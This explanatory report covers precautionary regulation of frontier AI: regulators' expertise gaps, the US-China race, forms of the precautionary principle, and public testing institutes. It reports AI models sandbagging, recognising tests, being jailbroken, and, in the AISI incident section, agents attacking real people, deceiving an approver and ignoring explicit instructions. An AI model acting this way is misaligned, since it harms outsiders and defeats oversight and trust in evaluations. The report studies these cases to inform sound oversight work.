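# Designing precautionary AI regulation when regulators lack technical expertise and rival states compete

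## What makes caution about frontier AI hard to legislate?

Precautionary regulation addresses a serious harm before anyone has established how likely the harm is or how it would happen. In artificial intelligence, the debate over such regulation centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether a company sells them or uses them only in-house. Legislating this caution is hard for two reasons. The officials who would write and enforce the law usually know much less about these models than the companies that train them, a difference called the knowledge gap. A government that slows its own companies must also consider that a rival state, chiefly China in the case of the United States, may not slow down.

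### Frontier AI and the harms people fear from it

Lawmakers have trouble even defining "frontier" AI. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts two definitions. The first follows ordinary usage and covers the most advanced models, so a model drops out of the law once better ones overtake it, even if it is still dangerous. The second is based on risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) uses it, defining frontier models as those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. CSET points out that a risk-based definition would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art. It also requires someone to judge which models are dangerous before the law applies, which officials find hard to do.

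Few companies can afford to build frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Of the "notable" models of 2024, a wider class than frontier models, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). For China, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) names Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba.

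Misuse and loss of control are among the harms that prompt most calls for caution. The main misuse concerns are cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people running it. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, for example, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

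The last is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation, and that this could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. As chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei sees the process from inside and also has a commercial stake in how governments respond. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also take the prospect seriously, but object that most tests of it use tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their own first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. A law against runaway self-improvement would therefore have to limit something researchers do not yet agree how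 to measure.

Much ordinary regulation waits for harm and then corrects it. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons in 2023 not to regulate frontier AI this way. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is released, and it is hard to keep its capabilities from spreading.

### Four ways to lack expertise

People use "regulators lack expertise" to describe several different problems, and fixing one can leave the others unsolved. Suppose an official has until Friday to decide whether a developer (a company that trains frontier AI models) may release a new model. She may not have the developer's test results, or she may have them but no staff who can interpret them. She may have excellent staff who tell her that the tests do not reliably measure what she wants to know. Or the right tests may exist but take until March to complete.

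Legislation helps most with regulators' access to information. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Some secrecy is justified by security or intellectual property, but it can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. Legislatures can require companies to disclose this information, and California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that this remedy assumes overseers could understand the information if they had it.

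Regulators need expert staff to understand frontier AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, cites a severe shortage of AI experts in the US federal government, which pays too little to recruit and keep them. An agency without its own specialists relies on the industry's, and the paper warns that companies' expertise is hard to separate from their interests. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI recommended that the US government ban the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that it described as state-controlled. The advice may have been sound, self-serving or both, and an official needs independent knowledge to tell. More funding helps. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Bullock (2026) credits the British institute with early successes.

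Better pay for regulators' staff does not help when nobody, including the developer, can reliably measure a model's safety. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues also list several reasons to distrust existing tests. Some models underperform during evaluation, which is called sandbagging. Others pass tests but fail in use. When researchers tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed. In another study, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training.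 Some of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments and may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, a regulator with access to everything a developer has could be unsure whether the model is safe, because the developer is unsure too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes further and argues that the usual remedies for a knowledge gap lose most of their effectiveness once the system under test can conceal its capabilities.

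Frontier AI also changes faster than legislation. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some rules written in the meantime miss their target. Several apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not count. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests using definitions that regulators can update faster than a statute, and starting early on new institutions because they take a long time to build. The alternative is to slow the technology down until government can keep up, which raises the question of whether rival states would slow down too.

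### Two races

Developers compete for customers, so a company that holds a model back for more testing can lose market share to one that does not. Each therefore has a reason to test less than it would like to. The companies could agree on common limits, but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. A national law avoids this problem. If it delays every developer in the country by the same two months, none of them falls behind another because of it. According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's proposal, possibly for this reason, though supporting a rule that does not yet exist commits them to little.

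No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so the race between states needs other remedies. One is an agreement that lets each side verify the other's compliance. The other is to stay far enough ahead that being cautious would not lose the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures Amodei backs for this purpose: restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a leader's outputs and so copies part of the leader's progress.

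A government that tightens chip controls to reduce the competitive risk of a slowdown may make its rival less willing to discuss one. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and to shut China out of global AI governance.

The objection that China will not stop has real force against a law that slows every American developer, but very little against one that makes those developers publish their test results. A strict national law can also push companies to move to a country with looser rules. A law meant to slow the race between companies would then set the country back in its race with other countries.

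### Two questions for any design

Two questions therefore apply to any proposed rule. What must an official be able to judge in order to apply it? And how much of its lead would the leading country lose if it adopted the rule and its rival did not? The lead here is the time the trailing country would need to reach the leader's present capability.

Suppose a law makes developers wait sixty days between finishing a model and releasing it. An official can enforce it by checking dates. The law must define "finishing", since companies keep adjusting models after the main training run, but a lawyer can write that definition without knowing whether the model is dangerous. How much of its lead over foreign rivals a developer loses depends on what has to wait. If only the release does, the developer can spend the sixty days using the model internally and training its successor. It loses revenue and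 feedback from users, but hardly any capability relative to a foreign rival, and the rival cannot distil the model while it has no access to it. However, the rule gives no protection against what the model might do inside the company. If the law also forbids internal use and further training for those sixty days, it covers that danger, but the lead shrinks by up to sixty days each time the rule applies.

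Under drug-style approval, nothing goes on the market until an official finds that the evidence shows it to be safe enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, proposes regulating AI on the model of aircraft, cars and drugs. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block any model it found unacceptably risky. Deciding what is unacceptable is a scientific judgement. A drug regulator can base it on clinical trials, but an AI regulator has no comparable measure of a model's risk, and more access or staff would not provide one.

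The lead lost to an approval process is also harder to estimate in advance, because the process ends when the official is satisfied rather than on a set date. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European system. He cites this figure to argue for speeding up medicine, not to predict how long AI approval would take, but even a process a tenth as long would take more than eight months for each model.

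A regulator's lack of expertise also causes different problems under a waiting period than under an approval rule. A waiting period ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, so an official who can't evaluate models lets every one through sixty days late. Under an approval rule, the same official either blocks every model or approves whatever the developer submits. The waiting period is easier to enforce but guarantees less, and its value depends on someone using the time to learn. Amodei says he thought a slowdown was pointless in 2023 because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then.

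### Five positions

People who accept that both difficulties are real still want different things from government.

- President Donald Trump wants the United States to win the race first, and answered the call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports.
- Winter and Bullock want to build options, which means avoiding heavy regulation now while giving government the staff, information and powers to regulate well later.
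- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.
- The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.
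- Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, because they expect human and organisational change, more than the models' capabilities, to set the pace of AI's effects.

The people who hold these views are closer in practice than these sentences suggest. In the month Trump rejected a slowdown, his White House also announced the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei wants both to slow down and to keep the chip controls that hold China back. Kapoor and colleagues criticise a focus on slowing AI as the main defence, but grant that a slower pace can provide valuable time.

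## What does precaution require when both speed and delay are dangerous?

People who want to slow frontier AI fear a model that nobody can control, while those who want to win the race fear that a rival state will control the best models. Both say they are guarding against disaster, so each could call its own policy precautionary. Lawyers and philosophers have given that word at least three meanings, and whether it can settle any of the disagreement depends on which meaning the two sides use.

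### Three forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. West Germany adopted a forerunner in the 1970s, and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, identifies versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. Lawyers have since extended it to public health and to dangerous technologies in general. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, applies it to the possibility that AI threatens human survival.

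In its mildest form, the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Under this version, a government need not wait for proof that a model can help someone build a biological weapon before it makes developers test for this, but it still has to work out whether the tests are worth their cost.

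The second form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. It comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) held in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* requires whoever proposes an activity to make the case for its safety, rather than requiring the public to prove it dangerous. The statement covers any threat of harm, not only serious ones, and does not mention cost. How strict this form is depends on what the proponent has to prove. Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that a risky activity should not go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur. No new drug would meet that standard. A safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough, also puts the burden of proof on the developer but sets a lower standard.

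The third form, for catastrophes, is maximin, a rule from decision theory. As the philosopher Daniel Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, it tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for thinking this way. One is that people may be unable to put sharp probabilities on the outcomes and decide to assume the unfavourable ones. The other is that they may know the probabilities but still think worse outcomes deserve extra weight. The state of AI testing leaves regulators without sharp probabilities, so the first reason applies to them whether or not they accept the second.

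### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the mild form of the precautionary principle as a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand proof of harm before they will accept any rule. He objects to the strong form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own and the principle therefore forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between. Critics usually complain instead that it leads to too much regulation.

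Suppose a government considers halting frontier AI training for a year. The strong precautionary principle requires the halt, because without it a developer might build a system it cannot control. But the principle also forbids the halt, because a hostile state might use that year to build the same system first. A six-month halt carries some of each risk, so the principle rules it out on both grounds.

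Sunstein argues that many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook a rule's effects elsewhere in the system. This explains some of the AI debate too. Someone who has just read about an AI agent attacking a company's servers will think first of the dangers of speed, while someone who works on military planning will think first of the dangers of delay.

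Sunstein keeps the part of precaution that matches the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. He borrows a list of precautionary tools from the lawyer Richard Stewart: permission to regulate without certainty, a margin of safety, a requirement to use the best available technology, or a prohibition. The list matters for AI because much of the public argument equates precaution with a ban.

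### Two replies

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 by restricting maximin to the cases where it makes sense. In Steel's summary, it applies only when nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert the catastrophe, taking it sacrifices very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Others add that the threat must be realistic, and according to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this.

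A halt in one country fails two of Gardiner's conditions. It does not guarantee that the catastrophe will be averted, because other countries can keep building, and it is not a small sacrifice if the country loses its lead. Steel's criticism is more general. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to work, almost any sensible rule recommends it, so easy cases do not show what to do in hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single decision rule captures the practice.

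Steel instead proposes making precaution proportionate. In his account, any application of the precautionary principle has three adjustable parts: how much evidence is needed, how bad the harm must be, and what remedy follows. His consistency test requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. His efficiency test then selects the least costly of the precautions that pass.

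A rule that bans any activity that might possibly cause a catastrophe contradicts itself when applied to a national halt on AI development. It recommends the halt, but it also recommends against it, because a halt might possibly hand a catastrophic advantage to a rival. A regulator could demand more evidence, such as a documented mechanism and some experimental support. The rule would then support a halt without contradiction if the evidence for loss of control met that standard and the evidence for a rival's dominance did not. It can support requiring developers to give the government their safety test results at almost any standard of evidence, because nobody has a plausible account of how this requirement would cause a catastrophe.

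This answers Sunstein's objection by showing that some precautions survive it and giving a way to find them. But a regulator can often decide the result by choosing the standard of evidence. Steel points out that requiring a minimum of evidence does not help alone, since the harms of a precaution may also meet that minimum.

### Weighing the two dangers

When both dangers pass the evidence standard, someone has to weigh them. Suppose a slowdown lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *h* and raises the probability of a rival's dominance by *q*. Let *C* be the harm of the catastrophe, *D* the harm of the rival's dominance, and *B* the benefits people forgo while they wait. The slowdown pays when

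*h* × *C* > *q* × *D* + *B*.

In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, and a one-year slowdown cuts its probability from 10% to 8%, reducing expected harm by 2 units. The slowdown also raises the probability of the rival's dominance by 5 percentage points. If dominance counts as 30 units of harm, this adds 1.5 units of expected harm. Forgone benefits of 0.2 bring the total losses to 1.7, so the slowdown is narrowly justified. A second official who accepts all these forecasts but rates dominance at 50 units calculates losses of 2.7 and rejects the slowdown. The two officials would agree only if they both rated dominance above 36 units or both rated it below, and computer science can't determine the right rating.

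Both could accept a milder measure. Suppose it achieves half the safety gain, 1 percentage point, but raises the rival's chances by only 1 point and forgoes benefits of 0.05. It is then worthwhile for anyone who rates dominance below 95. Since the size of *q* matters at least as much as the size of *h*, it makes sense to ask how much of the lead each design would give up. *h* is also a net figure, because if a less careful rival takes over the frontier, the slowdown may reduce the risk of catastrophe by less than its supporters expect, or increase it.

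Maximin cannot help these officials, because it compares only the worst outcomes and ignores their probabilities. If a rival's dominance counts as 100, the worst outcome is equally bad with or without the slowdown. Counting dominance as only 30 doesn't help in this example, because the slowdown still leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, so its worst outcome is still a catastrophe. Taken literally, maximin even slightly favours speed, because a catastrophe after a year of forgone benefits is slightly worse than a catastrophe without them.

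Some writers base precaution on a different rule, minimax regret, which compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here it favours the slowdown, because the largest possible regret from going fast is nearly 100, for a catastrophe that waiting would have prevented, while the largest from waiting is about 30. It still favours the slowdown when dominance counts as 50, even though the sum of expected harms then favours going fast. So two rules that are both called precaution disagree about the same policy.

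### Waiting to learn

People may know more after a delay, a benefit that the sum above leaves out. Using the example of wilderness development, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this gives an extra reason to put off a choice nobody can undo.

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to build a dam worth 16 in a valley. Left alone, the valley is worth 30 if a rare species lives there and nothing if it does not, with even odds. Its expected value is 15, so a planner who has to choose today builds the dam. If a survey will settle the question in a year and waiting costs 1, the planner has an even chance of keeping a valley worth 30 or building a dam worth 16. That averages 23, or 22 after the cost of waiting, which is 6 more than building today. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value. Proposals that governments gather information and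 prepare powers now, so that they can regulate well later, rest on the same reasoning.

Now suppose there is a neighbouring state upstream. If it builds its own dam during the survey year, the valley dries out and there is no water left for a second dam, so waiting no longer guarantees that the choice stays open. Once the chance of a dam upstream exceeds about 26%, the planner should build at once, without the survey. The case for waiting is weaker when both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. How much weaker it is for AI depends on which loss is harder to undo. A developer cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. Companies that fall behind do sometimes catch up, though a state that used a temporary lead to entrench itself might not allow that.

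Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea of waiting to learn to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology is. A planner does not know whether the disaster is coming, but grows more confident that it is not with each year that passes without one. The best policy is to let sectors adopt slowly at first and faster later, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

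Their numerical example gives very long waits. It assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average delay of 20 years before it happens, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. It also assumes that half the sectors that have adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it after a disaster. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. By then, the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen to about 3% if none has happened yet. If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

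Surprisingly, faster growth justifies slower adoption in the model. A more powerful technology does more damage if things go wrong, and when the long-run gains are enormous, reaching them a few years later loses little. The result reverses if the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output. This argument is a good reply to anyone who says that AI's benefits are too large to allow delay. But the model has no rival in it. The second reason assumes that the gains will still be there for whoever waits, and a competitor could take some of them. The model is also about using AI across the economy rather than training it. A country could in principle slow adoption and keep its lead in training, though it would give up some of the revenue that pays for the next AI model.

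Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time alone brings knowledge. He assumes that harms show up only when people use the technology, so a planner who waits learns nothing. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it proves harmful, damage of 4 per period. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 30% expects to lose 0.2 by adopting it in the first period, but then learns whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. With the next period's benefits discounted by a tenth, the chance to continue safely is worth 0.63, so the planner should adopt. If stopping were impossible, the expected loss over the two periods would be 0.38, which would favor caution.

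Gans considers harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which a society can learn from and recover from. Releasing a model to find out whether it helps people start a pandemic would be too dangerous. People have to learn about that kind of risk through laboratory tests and closely monitored use, and a delay helps only to the extent that they use it to run informative tests.

### Howell's case for regulating uses

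Bronwyn Howell, a fellow of the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), doubts that regulators can do this kind of weighing at all. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues for regulating specific applications instead of passing one overarching law for AI models. Howell (2024) gives her reasons in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*. She argues that risk management works when people know roughly what can go wrong, but with generative AI they do not, and no rule can prevent a harm that nobody could have foreseen. She concludes that some harm is inevitable and that governments should concentrate on redress and insurance.

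In the interview *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss the early rule that a man with a flag must walk in front of a motor car. Legislators were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, and were unprepared when the flag was no longer there. *Law Proofing the Future* takes a similar view of hurried legislation and disputes that rapid technological change needs equally rapid lawmaking.

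Howell's proposal does well on both questions that apply to any design. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool by its results on patients without understanding how frontier models work, and a rule about diagnostic tools hardly reduces a developer's lead. After-the-fact remedies also have some theoretical support. Using a second model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that liability and similar instruments do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

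This approach leaves out some harms. If a model escapes control inside a developer's own computers, or a foreign government steals it, there is no application to regulate. Redress works only if money can repair the harm and the company can still pay. Howell also mentions that a Stanford group counted only 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, a tiny number compared with the number of uses. But that was before developers gave AI agents much freedom to act, and a low count of ordinary accidents is weak evidence about rare disasters.

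The insurance proposal has its own problem, because an insurer setting a premium needs some idea of what could happen and how often, and Howell says nobody has that. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) agree with him that people cannot yet list the possible catastrophes from frontier AI, let alone give them probabilities. They also ask how anyone would estimate the damages on which Acemoglu and Lensman's best policy depends. They propose guessing systematically. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, a separate team of underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and both would repeat the exercise. American terrorism insurance provides a precedent, since the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The estimates would be rough, but they would at least give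 officials values of *h* and *q* to argue about.

### Can precaution and innovation share a rule?

Opponents of precaution advocate an innovation principle. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so government should encourage them and add safeguards where necessary. Kim Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that the mild forms of the two principles are compatible because both follow from the same calculation.

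Signal detection theory, which deals with setting alarms, can be used to calculate how strong the evidence of danger should be before a regulator blocks an AI model. The regulator can make two mistakes: blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. The threshold is the probability that the model is safe times the loss from wrongly blocking it, divided by the probability that it is dangerous times the loss from wrongly allowing it. Evidence meets the threshold if it is at least that many times as likely to appear when the model is dangerous as when it is safe. When the threshold is close to zero, almost any evidence is enough and the regulator should act at once, as the precautionary principle recommends. When it is very large, almost no evidence is strong enough and the innovation principle applies. In between, the regulator should look at the test results.

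An official whose tests cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones should either block every model or approve every model, and a small change in one guess can reverse the choice. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, allowing a dangerous one does 100 units of harm, and blocking a safe one does 4. Blocking every model then does an expected 3.8 units of harm per model, while approving every model does 5, so the official should block them all. If blocking a safe model does 6 units of harm instead, blocking every model does 5.7 per model, and the official should approve them all. Kaivanto adds that when the public stops trusting the science, each interest group falls back on its own estimate of the harms, and the groups polarise.

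The reconciliation works only for people who treat the harm from either mistake as finite. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify any risk of human extinction will not accept the division, nor will someone who thinks no speculative fear could justify stopping research.

It also needs the costs of mistakes, which Kaivanto suggests finding through regulatory sandboxes, trials of limited size and length in which a company tests a product while the regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator popularised these trials from 2016. Kaivanto thinks they suit particular applications but not the general-purpose models underneath, because such a model has too many possible uses for anyone to identify credibly what a mistake would cost. Watching a lending tool treat a few thousand borrowers for six months could help a regulator estimate the cost of that tool's mistakes, but it would reveal little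 about the cost of being wrong about the underlying model, which may also be able to write malware.

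## How much do regulators know, and can they learn enough?

To weigh the dangers of speed and delay, a government needs test results and forecasts, most of which still come from the companies it would regulate. It can produce its own only if it employs people who can test frontier models. The main public bodies in this field are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU AI Office.

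### Money, powers and access

CAISI is part of NIST, the American federal standards agency. It was the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department announced its conversion into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its budget at $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 at $28.0 million, though the same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole by about 14%. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had told Congress in January that CAISI could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

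The administration wants CAISI to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse China's best models, and speed up the global adoption of American AI. The same small staff would therefore examine companies' products and help promote them. CAISI has no power of its own to demand a model or block one, and Washington's 2026 decisions to block models rested on export-control law. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on CAISI. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can change the centre's mission by announcement, as Lutnick did.

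AISI has far more money. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

AISI also sees models before the public does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes tests the institute ran on a snapshot of a model before its release. But AISI gets this access through voluntary agreements with developers (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026), and it is a research organisation inside a ministry and has no power to stop a release. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether the voluntary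 approach needed a review, since AISI's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the government would enforce existing law and was discussing further policy.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. The Commission counted more than 125 staff in the Office in 2025, but they include lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as technologists. The Office also hires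 on the EU's common pay scales. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so the Office has less power over models that developers use only in-house.

### What a well-funded institute can find

In July 2026 AISI set AI agents a hacking challenge to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran two versions of the exercise a total of 122 times, with seven models. In ten runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

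AISI was partly to blame. Its staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the behaviour went on for up to three days before a general security alert exposed it. AISI stopped everything within an hour of the alert. Although it is among the best-funded public testers, AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

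The October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, was better work. The model had described the people it was deceiving as simulated, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it had honestly mistaken its target for part of the exercise. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the worst step and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They either let the model carry on, in a simulation with no internet connection, or asked it directly whether carrying on would harm anyone.

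After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When the researchers let it continue instead, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When explicitly instructed not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A regulator who relied on a model's answers about right and wrong would have learned very little about what it does on a long, difficult task.

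The team then tested eight models on 100 new simulated challenges, and six of the models sometimes attempted to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Anthropic's newer models did this less often than Mythos 5 or not at all. But they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising tests, which an official would need to know when deciding whether to allow the next model.

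AISI could not have done any of this without the developers, who let it read the models' full reasoning (the text a model produces before it acts) and run the models with their filters off. It agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers at both organisations could read the unredacted transcripts. But AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model, and its proposed explanation depends on those details. AISI's researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect. Anthropic, which published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day, said its internal systems would have flagged the conduct immediately, but outsiders cannot confirm this without access to those systems.

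The investigation appeared 87 days after AISI discovered the incident. By then Anthropic had already released newer models.

### Ways to build public expertise

Higher pay is the most direct method. AISI pays a technical allowance on top of civil-service salaries, and its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, offers researchers between £65,000 and £145,000. The allowance makes up nearly half of pay at the top level. A mid-level researcher on £110,000 costs about £128,000 with pension contributions, so the extra £120 million would pay for over 900 researcher-years if AISI spent it all on researchers, but AISI also needs computing power for testing.

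Industry pays top researchers far more. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most modern AI models, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. That is about 245 times CAISI's annual budget, though the deal also gave Google a licence to his company's technology. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later. Governments can't match such offers, so they must look for good researchers who will accept less money in return for public service, freedom to publish and access to several companies' models. Hiring them takes months, and security clearance can take longer. Clearance usually requires two years' recent residence in Britain for the middle levels and ten years' for the highest, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

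Secondments are quicker because the specialist comes on loan from another employer. American agencies can borrow people from universities and non-profits for two years, and extend the loan by another two, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays the salary, so the loan can be cheap for the agency. But the specialist leaves just as they have learned how the agency works. If the agency borrows from a developer, it also gets someone whose employer has an interest in the outcome.

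Federally funded research and development centres are an older American way around civil-service pay limits. A university, non-profit or company runs each centre under a long-term government contract, sets its own salaries and must avoid conflicts of interest. Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories have this status, and some already have supercomputers and staff cleared for nuclear secrets. Giving one of them a new testing programme might take months. Founding a new centre would probably take years, because the government would have to choose an operator, equip secure buildings and recruit from the same small pool of experts. The government also pays the operator's overheads on top of the salaries, and it still needs its own officials who can judge the advice.

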